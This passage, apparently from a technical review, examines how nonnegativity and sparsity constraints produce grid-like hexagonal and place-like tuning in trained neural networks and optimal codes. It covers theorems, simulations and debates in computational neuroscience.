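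Grid cells come in groups called modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Dorrell and colleagues applied their condition to two hypothetical grid cells from different modules. The pair satisfied the condition unless one module's lattice frequency was close to an integer multiple of the other's. When it was an integer multiple, they found a rotation that gave different nonnegative tuning curves.

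A one-dimensional version shows how this can happen. Take two wave-shaped units, one with twice the frequency of the other:

z₁ = 1 + cos θ

z₂ = 1 − cos 2θ

The ratio z₂/z₁ is 2(1 − cos θ), which is at most 4, so the dots stay at least 14° from the second unit's axis and the rotation above is allowed again. It turns the first unit into 0.49(1 + cos θ)², a narrower bump with the same peak, and the second into a curve with two humps. If the frequency ratio is √2 instead of 2, the two waves eventually come close to every combination of values, including those in which only one unit is active, so the rotation is no longer allowed.

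So an experimenter could find either a broad wave or a narrower bump in nonnegative populations with identical geometry. Dorrell and colleagues attribute grid cells' separate modules to their non-integer frequency ratios. Other theories favour these ratios because they encode space more efficiently.

### One source per unit

Related proofs concern which variables a unit responds to. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) consider a population of units whose activities are linear functions of several independent sources (underlying variables, such as position or the location of an object) plus a bias. They prove that if the activities must be nonnegative and the population's total variance is fixed, each unit responds to at most one source in the code with the least energy.

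The reason is that mixing sources requires a larger bias. Suppose two independent sources, e₁ and e₂, both range from −a to a. A unit that carries only one source needs a bias of a to stay nonnegative. A mixed unit, 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂, can fall as low as −1.4a, because independent sources sometimes reach their extremes together, so it needs a bias of 1.4a. Its partner, 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, needs the same bias. The two pairs of units have the same total variance, but the squared biases add up to 3.92a² for the mixed pair and 2a² for the separate pair.

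Whittington and colleagues also trained linear networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent sources. The networks separated the sources only when they combined nonnegative activities with penalties on both activity and weights. Sparsity constraints did not separate the sources, so Whittington and colleagues attribute the effect of ReLUs in these networks to nonnegativity rather than sparsity.

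In these linear codes, nonnegativity aligns units with individual sources but doesn't localize their tuning. Each unit's activity is proportional to its source's distance from one end of the source's range, so its tuning curve is a straight ramp that reaches zero only at that end.

Independence is a stronger assumption than necessary. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether units separate the sources depends mostly on whether the sources can take their extreme values together. Suppose two uncorrelated sources have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, a unit that adds them needs a bias of 2 to stay nonnegative, and its squared bias of 4 is more than the total of 2 for two separate units. If some combinations never occur, so that the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed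 unit needs a squared bias of only 1.44, and mixing uses less energy.

Their full necessary and sufficient condition is again that the convex hull of the data contains an ellipse, this time in the space of the sources. In one test, removing a single data point switched the optimal code from separate to mixed. Nonlinear networks showed the same trend in experiments. Networks that had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel, and where in the region it was, mixed the two variables when the training data left out the corners of their joint range, but not when it left out the diagonal.

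The earlier results assume that the sources reach the network through perpendicular directions. The other main theorem in Dorrell and colleagues' *Convex Efficient Coding* allows any linearly independent directions. For autoencoders with a linear encoder, a linear decoder and nonnegative hidden activities, it gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every source to be represented and each hidden unit to carry at most one source. The ellipse now depends on the angles between the directions, because the weight penalty is lower when sources with similar directions have similar encodings. This can cause sources to mix or to separate when they otherwise would not.

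The theorem assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs its data perfectly, so a rare extreme value affects the range as much as a common one. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues found that a network that can trade accuracy for lower energy ignores very improbable points. Whether a trained network separates two variables may therefore depend on both whether and how often their extreme combinations occur.

### Optimal codes and trained networks

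These proofs describe optimal codes, and the convexity they rely on generally requires more units than data points. The one-source theorem avoids this requirement because its optimal code needs only one unit per source. Dorrell and colleagues' convex problems include one form of SAE, which penalizes the square of each unit's total activity. But in practice, researchers train SAEs on far more activations than they have hidden units, so convexity doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimum.

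Even an optimal code may not have a unique geometry. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) uses a toy model with four ReLU units whose preferred angles are 90° apart, like those of the cricket's neurons. A common offset, which can take any value, shifts the units' tuning curves without changing their shape. With an offset of zero, the activity patterns for 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are perpendicular. With an offset of 45°, each of these angles activates two units at 0.71, and neighbouring patterns have a dot product of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the angle exactly from either code, and both use the same energy. The uniqueness theorem applies to the tuning curves for a given set of dot products, so it doesn't determine which of the two codes a network will have.

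Training a network only to compute the right function constrains its representations even less. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies parameter changes that leave a network's function unchanged. In a wide enough network with ReLU-like units, these changes can bring the correlation between the network's similarity matrix and any reference matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever function the network computes. For P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough, which is 4,949 for 100 inputs.

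Dorrell and colleagues argue that regularization removes most of this freedom, because a penalty on activity or weights suppresses units that the function doesn't need. Their argument is a good reason to expect meaningful tuning in a strongly regularized network, but a weaker one if the penalties were small or training stopped well short of the minimum.

### What the readout has to recover

Whether nonnegative units have ramps or bumps depends on what has to be decoded from them and how. The energy-minimizing problem makes this easy to see, because we can change the target and leave everything else alone. In an optimal code, each tuning curve has the form

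[k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + …]₊

with one function u for each number that the readout has to recover. All the units share these functions, and only the coefficients k differ from unit to unit.

If the only target is I, there is a single u, and each unit responds to one side of it, which gives the ON and OFF ramps. Other targets give bumps under the same nonnegativity constraint, energy penalty and optimality conditions. If the readout has to recover both cos θ and sin θ, for angles spread evenly around a circle, there are two such functions, a cosine and a sine. Any weighted sum of them is another cosine, so each unit's tuning curve is a truncated cosine that covers half the circle. If the readout has a separate output for each of T equally common positions, equal to 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, the code that uses the least energy gives every position its own unit.

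The type of decoder matters because a linear readout can only produce weighted sums of the tuning curves, so the curves must be able to add up to the required functions of I. A nonlinear decoder could compute any function of I from one noiseless ramp, without bumps.

Salinas reached a similar conclusion for noisy neurons. He searched numerically for the sensory tuning curves whose weighted sums could best approximate a class of downstream functions, which represented an animal's motor responses. The populations had two, four or eight neurons, with firing rates between 0 and 40 spikes per second. The optimal tuning curves had single peaks when the downstream functions oscillated, and were monotonic when those functions only rose or only fell. Changing how often each stimulus occurred affected the widths and positions of the curves, but never made peaked curves monotonic by itself.

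Those simulations allowed only peaked and monotonic curves. In further simulations, Salinas required only that the responses be positive and bounded and that the readout weights be sparse. The optimal curves varied much more in shape and often had several peaks, but how monotonic they were still depended on the downstream functions. For functions that varied freely in the middle of the stimulus range and took more predictable values at the ends, the best populations mixed peaked and monotonic curves. Neurons in visual area V4 show a similar mix in their responses to binocular disparity, the difference in an object's position between the two eyes' images.

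## Experiments that switch nonnegativity on and off: grid-like tuning

Experiments can test whether nonnegativity also matters when a network is trained. Many of them are about grid-like tuning, and some of the simplest used simulated place cells as inputs.

### Principal components of place-cell activity

In *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA*, Dordek, Meir and Derdikman simulated an animal wandering over a flat area with 625 place cells scattered across it. A single output unit summed the place cells' activities through adjustable weights. The weights followed a form of Hebbian rule that makes them converge to the first principal component of the inputs. Plotting each weight at the location of its place cell gives a map of the unit's spatial tuning.

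When the weights could take either sign, the map settled into a square-like pattern. Dordek and colleagues then added a rule that set negative weights to zero, and the map became a hexagonal lattice, whether the weights started out random or already formed stripes or squares.

A gridness score measures how hexagonal each pattern is by comparing the map's autocorrelation (its similarity to shifted copies of itself) with rotated versions of that autocorrelation. A hexagonal lattice scores high because it matches itself after turns of 60° and 120° but not after turns of 30°, 90° or 150°. Over about 1,500 simulations, the average score was 0.32 without the nonnegativity constraint and 1.01 with it, while a similar score for square lattices fell from 0.66 to 0.07. When the principal components were computed directly, without a network, the hexagonal score also rose, from 0.26 to 1.07, and the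 square score fell from 0.81 to 0.07, so the learning rule is unlikely to be the cause of the change.

The hexagons also depended on the inputs. Ordinary Gaussian place fields, which are never negative, produced none even with nonnegative weights. Dordek and colleagues found that the signal had to average zero. They achieved this by giving each place field a negative surround, using the rate of change of the place cells' activity, or subtracting a running average from the output.

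Constraining the weights did not stop the output unit's activity from going negative. If every input averages zero, any weighted sum of the inputs also averages zero, so the unit's activity must be negative somewhere unless it is zero everywhere. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about units whose activity can't be negative.

### Where the periodicity comes from

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, treat constraints on activities and on weights within one theory. They start from a single unit that has to help reproduce the activity of many place cells:

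minimize ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + s(g), with |g| = 1

Here P lists the activity of every place cell at every location, and g lists the unit's own activity at every location. The first term is the error that remains when the unit reconstructs the place cells' activity with the best possible weights. The second term penalizes negative activity. If we eliminate the activities instead of the weights, we get a problem of the same form for the weights, which is why the two kinds of constraint have similar effects.

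Without the penalty, the best g is the top principal component of the place cells' activity. If identical place fields cover the floor evenly, the principal components are close to plane waves, which are parallel stripes of the form cos(k · x + φ). The wave vector k points across the stripes, and a longer k means narrower stripes. The share of the place cells' activity that a wave can account for depends only on a single place field's power at that wave's frequency.

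A Gaussian field has the most power at frequency zero and less at every higher frequency. The best waves are therefore the broadest ones that fit into the room, so the room sets their scale. A field with a negative surround is different. If we model it as a difference of two Gaussians with equal volumes and widths σ₁ and σ₂, its power is proportional to

(exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2))²

where k is now the length of the wave vector. This is zero at k = 0, because the centre and surround cancel, and it is small again at high frequencies. It peaks in between, at

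k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the preferred waves have a wavelength of about 6.5σ₁. This fits the simulations by Dordek and colleagues, in which the lattice spacing grew almost linearly with the width of the place fields.

Using the rate of change of place-cell activity also gives the inputs a preferred frequency, even without a negative surround. It multiplies the power at each frequency k by k², so the power spectrum of even a plain Gaussian of width σ peaks at k = 1/σ.

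Because the place fields are round, the best wave vectors all have the same length but can point in any direction, so they form a ring around zero. Any mixture of waves from this ring reconstructs the place cells equally well, so the objective again leaves the tuning of single units undetermined. The pattern a signed unit learns then depends on the room, because only certain waves fit into it. A small ring passes near few of these waves, most of them parallel to the walls, and they combine into a square lattice. A large ring passes near many, and the unit learns an irregular mixture of them.

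### Why nonnegativity selects the hexagon

Sorscher and colleagues approximate the penalty by a polynomial in g to see what it does. The constant term makes no difference, the linear term affects only the unit's average activity, and the condition |g| = 1 already fixes the quadratic term. The cubic term is the first that distinguishes between mixtures of waves on the ring. Because the penalty applies to negative values, it favours patterns for which g³, averaged over the floor, is high.

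The cube of a sum of waves expands into products of three waves. Each product averages to zero unless the three wave vectors can sum to zero (k and −k describe the same wave, so either may be used). Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they point 120° apart. Three waves in these directions add up to a hexagonal lattice when their peaks coincide. Scaled to a variance of 1, this lattice has an average cube of 0.82, compared with zero for stripes and square lattices.

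The cubic argument assumes a weak penalty on negative activity, but a ReLU allows no negative activity at all. To check this stricter case, we can suppose that a unit must represent one of these patterns and can stay nonnegative only by adding a constant. The constant carries no information about position, but it adds its square to the unit's mean squared activity. We can therefore reasonably measure the added activity, relative to the pattern, as the squared constant divided by the pattern's variance.

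| Pattern | Lowest value | Variance | Squared offset / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cosine (stripes) | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two crossed cosines (square lattice) | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Three cosines at 120° (hexagonal lattice of peaks) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same three cosines upside down (hexagonal lattice of holes) | −3 | 1.5 | 6 |

Two crossed cosines need a large constant offset to become nonnegative because both reach −1 at some locations. Three cosines with wave vectors 120° apart can't all reach −1 together if their peaks coincide. Their wave vectors sum to zero, so their phases at any location also sum to zero, up to whole turns, whereas three phases of 180° would sum to one and a half turns. The sum of the cosines is lowest where all three phases are 120° and each cosine is −0.5. For n equal waves with no such relation between them, the squared offset is 2n times the variance of the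 pattern, so irregular mixtures of many waves need a larger offset for their variance than stripes or squares. Dorrell and Whittington credit Dordek's group with the idea that hexagons are efficient to make positive.

The last row of the table has the same waves as the row above it, with the sign reversed, and four times the cost. The selection of hexagons depends on treating a pattern and its negative differently, which many other nonlinearities also do. Sorscher and colleagues note that almost any constraint with a cubic term in its expansion should favour hexagons, so this preference is not unique to nonnegativity.

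None of this applies to a one-dimensional variable, because the ring of wave vectors then contains only k and −k, and no three of these can sum to zero.

### Path-integrating networks

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in recurrent networks that had learned path integration. Cueva and Wei used tanh units, which can go negative, and had the network output its x and y coordinates. Many of the grids were square rather than hexagonal, and other units had bands. Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to predict the activity of place cells and head direction cells. Its grid-like units were in a linear layer trained with heavy dropout, which silences units at random. Sorscher and colleagues later found that these units had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise.

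Neither network had a nonnegativity constraint on the relevant units, but the two also differed in architecture and target. Sorscher and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison. They trained a network of 4,096 recurrent units to predict the activity of 512 place cells with negative surrounds from the velocity of a simulated animal in a box 2.2 metres square. With tanh units, the network developed irregular, roughly periodic patterns. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, many units developed regular hexagonal lattices.

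The average grid score was higher with ReLU than with tanh at every strength of weight decay tested. Both versions could path-integrate accurately inside the box as long as the weight decay wasn't too strong, so failure at the task doesn't explain the tanh network's lack of hexagons. ReLU also differs from tanh in other ways, such as having no upper limit. But a penalty on negative activity, used in place of the ReLU, also produced hexagons, which is good evidence that nonnegativity was the relevant difference.

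They found the same pattern of results in three architectures: a one-layer network like Dordek's, the network of Banino and colleagues, and their own. The missing combination in the table comes from Dordek's simulations with nonnegative weights.

| Place fields | Activities or weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, no surround | Either sign | Square lattices |
| Negative surround | Either sign | Irregular, roughly periodic patterns |
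| Negative surround | Nonnegative | Hexagonal lattices |
| Plain Gaussian | Nonnegative | No hexagonal lattices |

Even in the ReLU networks, many units lacked hexagonal tuning. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists average grid scores of 0.18 for the network of Banino and colleagues and 0.48 for a 2019 version of the model by Sorscher and colleagues. About 25% of units in the first and 56% in the second scored above 0.37, a common threshold for calling a unit a grid cell. The 0.48 average is well below Dordek's 1.01, probably because the recurrent network also contains many irregular units.

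Evidence is mixed on whether the networks need their hexagonal units. In the model by Sorscher and colleagues, silencing the units with the highest grid scores made path integration much worse, while silencing those with the lowest scores made little difference. But Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies by another group in which networks path-integrated using band-like units and could do so without the grid-like ones. One later explanation is that the bands track position along two directions, and the loss then causes the network to combine them into a lattice. If so, the lattice is a by-product of the target and the constraint, and its presence doesn't show that path integration requires it.

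### The dispute over the target

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the grid-like units came from particular modelling choices and did not follow from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or linear units, on targets that included coordinates and plain Gaussian place cells. Grid-like units appeared only for particular targets, so a ReLU is not enough to give a path-integrating network grid-like tuning.

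A negative surround wasn't always enough to produce grid-like tuning either. In a sweep of difference-of-Gaussians targets, most of the ReLU networks within the range where the theory predicts lattices had grid scores no higher than smoothed noise with its negative values removed. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete also doubted the grid score, because artificial units with scores as high as 1.3 often looked nothing like grid cells. If they are right, the percentages of grid cells reported above are too high.

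Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered it with two further papers. Dorrell and Whittington cover the exchange in their January 2026 review. They don't consider sensitivity to parameters a fatal objection, since the brain could use the parameters that work. They are more worried about the unusual shape of the place fields, because many of the more realistic shapes lack the preferred frequency that the theory requires. They conclude that the theory is at best part of the explanation for grid cells.

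Sorscher and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that any stable spatial responses with the same correlations between locations could replace place cells as the target. The brain would still need some signal with those correlations, and Dorrell and Whittington see no evidence so far for the proposed link between place cells and grid cells.

Their other main objection is that, without path integration, the hexagonal lattices in these models fall into two groups rotated by 30° relative to each other, whereas neighbouring grid cells in the brain share an orientation. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. Dordek's simulations did reproduce the ratio of about 1.4 between the spacings of successive modules in the brain, but Dorrell and Whittington suspect that such ratios in these models come from the limited set of waves that fit into the room.

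The dispute is mostly about whether these networks explain the brain. It casts much less doubt on the finding that, for a suitable target, changing tanh to ReLU turns irregular patterns into hexagonal ones. The theory predicts that a plain Gaussian target won't produce hexagonal patterns, so the negative results with that target support the theory's account of the source of the periodicity.

### Hexagons from preserving distances

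Pettersen and colleagues obtained hexagonal units without place cells or path integration. As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, the loss Pettersen and colleagues used requires the distance between two activity patterns to match the distance between the corresponding positions. It gives most weight to pairs of positions within about σ of each other. All activities must be nonnegative, and every activity pattern has length 1.

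This loss also has a preferred frequency. A wave much longer than σ barely changes between nearby positions, so it does little to separate them. A very short wave makes nearby positions too different, or distant ones too similar. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the loss for codes that contain a single frequency and found it was lowest at an intermediate one. If σ is much larger than the room, the loss becomes ordinary similarity matching, and place-like codes are optimal again.

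Pettersen and colleagues got hexagons when they added a term in the L1 norm of the activity, but not when they used an L2 term. This would suggest that sparsity pressure matters as well as nonnegativity if the L1 term were a penalty, but its direction is unclear. Dorrell and Whittington call it a penalty, but it has a minus sign in the loss they print, so minimizing that loss would make the L1 norm larger. For a nonnegative activity pattern over N units with an L2 norm of 1, the L1 norm is 1 if a single unit is active and √N if all units are equally active. Increasing the L1 norm would therefore spread activity over more units, making it less sparse.

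The failure of the L2 term is also hard to interpret. If it was the L2 norm of each activity pattern, it couldn't have changed anything, because the constraint already fixes that norm at 1. Dorrell and Whittington describe the difference between L1 and L2 as a mathematical puzzle, so the L2 term may have been something else. Either way, the result is weak evidence that sparsity produces hexagons.

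Xu, Gao and colleagues report an apparent counterexample to the role of nonnegativity. Their networks developed hexagonal lattices whether their units were linear, tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU that can output slightly negative values). The target was plain Gaussian place cells. Average grid scores were 0.86 for the linear model and 0.87 for the nonlinear one, and more than 80% of units in each scored above 0.37.

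These networks needed a rescaling of the velocity input, called conformal normalization, to develop hexagonal patterns. It ensures that a small step moves the activity pattern by the same distance whichever way the animal is heading. Without it, the units developed stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns. Xu, Gao and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve nonnegativity. They argue that conformal normalization leaves only square and hexagonal lattices as possibilities, and that hexagonal lattices reconstruct the place cells better because more of their waves fall within the range of frequencies needed to represent a Gaussian.

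So hexagons can form without nonnegative activities. It is less clear whether they can form without any nonnegativity constraint, because the weights from the grid units to the place cells still had to be zero or positive. In Dordek's simulations, a constraint on the weights was enough to turn squares into hexagons. The ablations by Xu, Gao and colleagues removed the normalization but kept the constraint on the weights, so they don't show whether hexagons would form without it.

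Nonnegativity also doesn't guarantee hexagons. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a network that maps each position to a point on a torus and then to a pattern of 32 nonnegative activities with length 1. They trained it to preserve distances between nearby positions and to match a target size for the torus. Hexagonal lattices appeared only at intermediate sizes. The units had diffuse fields when the torus was small, and the fields became more like squares when it was large. The activities were nonnegative at every size, so nonnegativity can't explain the difference, and they leave open what does.

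This may help explain the puzzle about the L1 term. When patterns have a fixed length, raising their L1 norm moves each one closer to the pattern in which all units are equally active. The patterns therefore also move closer to one another, which makes the torus smaller. If Pettersen's L1 term did increase the norm, it may have worked by keeping the torus within the range of sizes that allows hexagons. No experiment described here tests this directly.

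In the experiments that changed only the nonnegativity constraint, signed units were periodic or nearly periodic when the input or target had a preferred frequency. Making the weights or activities nonnegative replaced their square or irregular patterns with hexagonal ones. Without a preferred frequency, nonnegative units in the same kinds of network did not form hexagonal lattices. Nonnegativity therefore determines the type of lattice in these models but does not create the periodicity.

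## Experiments that add or remove sparsity: place-like tuning

Most experiments on place-like tuning vary sparsity rather than nonnegativity, to find out whether it leaves each unit with a single field.

These experiments build on a method that Olshausen and Field published in 1996. Their model reconstructed small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned features, with a penalty that kept most features nearly inactive for any one patch. The features became small oriented edge filters, much like the receptive fields of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Activities in the model could be negative, so sparsity produced the filters without nonnegativity. Lufkin and colleagues note that without a sparsity criterion, PCA and autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their own input) tend to learn features that span the whole input. The 1996 result came from simulations, and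 a general proof of when sparse coding yields localized, oriented filters still seems to be missing.

### Place fields from grid cells

Franzius, Vollgraf and Wiskott (2007), in *From Grids to Places*, asked whether sparsity could turn grid-like tuning into place-like tuning. They simulated 100 grid cells, each with Gaussian fields on a hexagonal lattice, and added noise and small irregularities to match recordings from rats. They sampled the cells' activities at 200,000 points along a simulated rat's path. They then used independent component analysis (ICA) to find 100 weighted sums of these activities that were as independent of one another as possible, which here also made the sums sparse.

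The measure of sparseness was kurtosis, the average fourth power of a unit's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is high when a unit stays near its mean most of the time and occasionally moves far from it. ICA raised the average kurtosis from 2.8 for the grid cells to 27.3 for the output units, which is about the kurtosis of a unit that is fully on over 3% of the room and off elsewhere. Of the 100 output units, 75 had a single field, 6 had a few fields and 19 had no clear structure.

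The same inputs gave very different results when other methods chose the weights.

| How the weights were chosen | Average kurtosis | Units with a single field |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the grid cells' activity at one location | 9.9 | 49% |
| Copied, then refined by competitive learning | 10.2 | 60% |
| ICA | 27.3 | 75% |
| PCA | – | none |
| Slow feature analysis | – | none |
| Random mixtures | – | none |

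In competitive learning, only the units that respond most strongly to an input update their weights. Slow feature analysis finds weighted sums of its inputs that change as slowly as possible while the animal moves.

Slow feature analysis is the most informative control. Like ICA, it requires its outputs to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. Both methods computed 100 weighted sums of the same 100 inputs, so their outputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection, yet only ICA's outputs had place fields. A preference for sparseness was therefore enough to break the rotational symmetry.

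Nonnegativity did not affect the choice of weights. ICA's outputs can have either sign, and Franzius and colleagues removed the negative values afterwards by adding a constant to each unit's output. Adding a constant moves a tuning curve up or down without changing its shape, so this step can't have created the bumps.

But sparseness doesn't explain why the fields are connected. A unit's kurtosis is the same whether its active locations are adjacent or scattered around the room. The connectedness probably comes from the inputs. Grid cells' activity varies smoothly, so a weighted sum of them can't easily make a spot much smaller than the smallest grid fields, and the sparsest remaining response is a single spot of about that size. This fits the observations that the place fields were about as large as the smallest grid fields and that units could have more fields when they had too few grid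 cells as input.

*Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* applies nonnegative sparse coding to 600 simulated grid cells with four spacings, six orientations and 25 shifts. All 100 output units each developed a single place field, and the fields tiled the room. We can't attribute the improvement over ICA's 75% to nonnegativity, because the model also had six times as many inputs and a different learning algorithm.

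Sparsity can also localize a code that a network has learned from images. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) fed the simulated view of a moving animal through several layers of slow feature analysis. These layers produced a distributed, grid-like code for position and orientation, and a final sparse-coding step made it local. Whether the final units resembled place cells, head direction cells or spatial-view cells depended only on how the animal moved.

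### Autoencoders with and without a penalty

In *Place cells may simply be memory cells*, Benna and Fusi (2021) propose that place fields are a by-product of memory compression. Successive experiences are often alike, so the hippocampus could save capacity by storing only what is new in each. Their model is a sparse autoencoder with 300 input units and 600 hidden units, trained with an algorithm similar to Olshausen and Field's. Because the hidden layer is larger than the input, the compression comes from keeping few hidden units active (7.5% to 10% in the memory tests).

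For those tests, Benna and Fusi made families of related patterns. Each family began with a random pattern of on and off units, and they made its members by redrawing each unit with a fixed probability. When that probability was 40%, members of the same family had a correlation of 0.36. The trained autoencoder gave them less similar codes, especially in large families, while an encoder with fixed random weights didn't benefit from larger families. The autoencoder could also store more patterns than the random encoder or a readout directly from the inputs.

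When Benna and Fusi applied the same model to simulated navigation, its units developed place fields. The fields kept shifting with the animal's recent experience but remained stable enough to decode its position from them. They argue that much of what an animal senses depends on where it is, so a code that compresses sensory experience will reflect position. The comparison with random weights tested memory capacity, so it doesn't show whether the place fields would have disappeared without the sparsity pressure.

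Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) do address this with a comparison in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*. They collected 10,000 images at random positions and viewing angles in each of four simulated arenas, then trained convolutional autoencoders to compress each image into the activities of 1,000 ReLU units and rebuild it. The "sparse" networks had an extra penalty on these activities, which the "dense" networks lacked. They stopped training both at the same reconstruction error.

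Most units in the sparse networks had one or two place fields, while many units in the dense networks were active almost everywhere and had no defined fields. A linear decoder recovered position equally well from both kinds of network, so the penalty changed the tuning of single units without adding information about position. The dense networks also had ReLU units, so nonnegativity alone did not produce place-like tuning here.

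Amil and colleagues tested a sparse network in arenas it had not seen during training. The number of place fields per unit was about the same as in the training arena, so the fields did not depend on memorizing images of one room.

### Why decorrelation acts as sparsity pressure

The penalty in these networks was not the usual L1 term. If Z is a matrix with one row for each of the m images in a training batch and one column for each of the n units, the penalty is

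λ‖I − ZᵀZ‖ / mn

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of ZᵀZ is the product of two units' activities, summed over all images. The penalty pushes this sum toward 0 for two different units and toward 1 for a unit paired with itself.

For ReLU units, the sum is 0 only if the two units are never active for the same image. Signed units could also make the sum 0 without being sparse, so the penalty creates sparsity only when combined with nonnegativity. Amil and colleagues did not test signed units, so their experiment shows that the combination was sufficient in these networks, but not that both the penalty and nonnegativity were necessary.

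A little algebra gives another way to see what the penalty does:

‖I − ZᵀZ‖² = ‖I − ZZᵀ‖² + n − m

The entries of ZZᵀ are dot products between the responses to different images. Since n − m is fixed, keeping units from overlapping is equivalent to making the responses to every pair of images perpendicular, however similar the images are. This is the reverse of similarity matching. Amil and colleagues did find that the penalty disrupted the relationship between how similar images are and how similar their codes are. They conclude that localized fields don't require a network to preserve similarity, contrary to the theory of Sengupta and colleagues.

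Because the penalty doesn't specify which images should activate the same unit, the need to reconstruct them probably determines this. If only one unit is active, the decoder receives little information beyond which unit it is, so reconstruction error is lowest when all the images that activate that unit look alike. When Amil and colleagues set one unit to its maximum and all others to zero, the decoder produced pictures that closely resembled training images. Images taken near one another tend to look alike, so the unit develops a place field.

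A repeat of the experiment used 100 ReLU units and one-second clips from a tone that rose steadily from 10 to 80 Hz. With the penalty, each unit responded to a narrow band of frequencies, and together the bands tiled the range. Without it, this tuning did not appear. The distribution of the data determined where the units' fields went. When most of the clips came from around 45 Hz, the fields crowded around that frequency.

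This may also help resolve an older disagreement. Wyss and colleagues reported in 2006 that a network trained for slowness developed place-like units, but slow feature analysis did not produce them in the simulations with grid cells. Franzius and colleagues suspected that the 2006 model contained a hidden mechanism that favours sparseness. Amil and colleagues describe the model's objective as temporal stability combined with pairwise decorrelation. If its units were nonnegative, the decorrelation could have been that mechanism.

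### Recurrent and predictive networks

Amil and colleagues shuffled their images, so their networks could not learn from the order in which an animal would see them. Other models learn from sequences. In *Time Makes Space* (Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2025), a simulated animal wanders through a room where many sensory signals vary smoothly but randomly with location. A recurrent network receives noisy versions of these signals, with some values missing, and is trained to reconstruct the complete set.

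With typical settings, about 10% of the hidden units had average firing rates above 0.1 Hz. About 80% of these units scored above 5 on a measure of spatial information, compared with an average of 0.29 for the input signals. Most of the firing maps shown have clear place fields. In two rooms joined by a tunnel, some units had more than one field, and in simulated three-dimensional rooms the fields were three-dimensional.

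The loss in Wang and colleagues' model penalizes the total firing rate of the hidden layer. Because the hidden units are ReLUs, their total firing rate is the L1 norm of their activity, so the penalty is a form of sparsity pressure. The model is therefore not a clear example of place fields without such pressure, although Wang and colleagues write that it needs no explicit sparsity constraint, unlike Benna and Fusi's model.

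Wang and colleagues' explanation of the fields also relies on the ReLU. A room's sensory signals trace out a curved surface in the space of all possible signals, and each ReLU unit is active on only one side of a flat boundary in that space. If the boundary cuts off a small part of the surface, the unit has a single field, just as a ReLU unit with a high enough threshold has a bump on a ring. If the boundary cuts the surface differently, the unit's activity can instead rise steadily along the animal's path. They argue that steadily rising units are less useful because the output has to reproduce many signals that vary in different ways. This agrees with the energy-minimizing codes described earlier, in which a single target gave ramps and richer targets could give bumps.

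Networks trained to predict what comes next can also develop place-like units. Amil and colleagues cite six such studies and suspect that prediction implicitly leads to compressed representations. In one of these studies, by Levenstein and colleagues (2024), a recurrent network predicted an animal's upcoming visual observations. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, obtained place-like units by training a recurrent network to path-integrate and to keep position decodable from its activity. Their network did not rely on grid cells.

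It's unclear how reliable these recipes are. *Network mechanisms for statistical learning and place field formation in the hippocampus* (Lane, Simos and Priestley, 2024) reports that models with activity constraints or predictive objectives often failed to learn place fields in simple navigation simulations. An autoencoder worked better when its loss included a term for the dimensionality of its hidden activity (roughly, the number of independent directions in which the activity varies). Sparse codes arose naturally when the units were nonnegative and training balanced reconstruction against higher dimensionality.

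Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how the activation function interacts with another pressure. It is a conference abstract without numbers, so it is weak evidence so far. But it fits the results of Amil and colleagues, whose decorrelation penalty also increased the dimensionality of the code. They found an L1 penalty less reliable, partly because it left more units permanently inactive. Making nonnegative units respond to different inputs may therefore matter more than limiting the network's total activity.

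### Localized weights without a sparsity penalty

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained localized receptive fields from an ordinary classification task. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of random 28-by-28-pixel texture, one with correlations over about 3 pixels and the other over about 6. They made the textures by passing smooth Gaussian noise through a saturating function, which pushed pixel values toward two extremes and created sharp edges. The statistics were translation-invariant, meaning they were the same everywhere in the image.

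The network classified more than 98% of the textures correctly. About half of its hidden units had weights close to zero everywhere except in one small region of the image, and these regions were spread across the image. The other half had wave-like weights that covered all of it. The training objective contained only the classification error, so the localized weights didn't require a sparsity penalty. They didn't require nonnegative activations either, because the hidden units used the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Ingrosso and Goldt also found localized weights with ReLU units.

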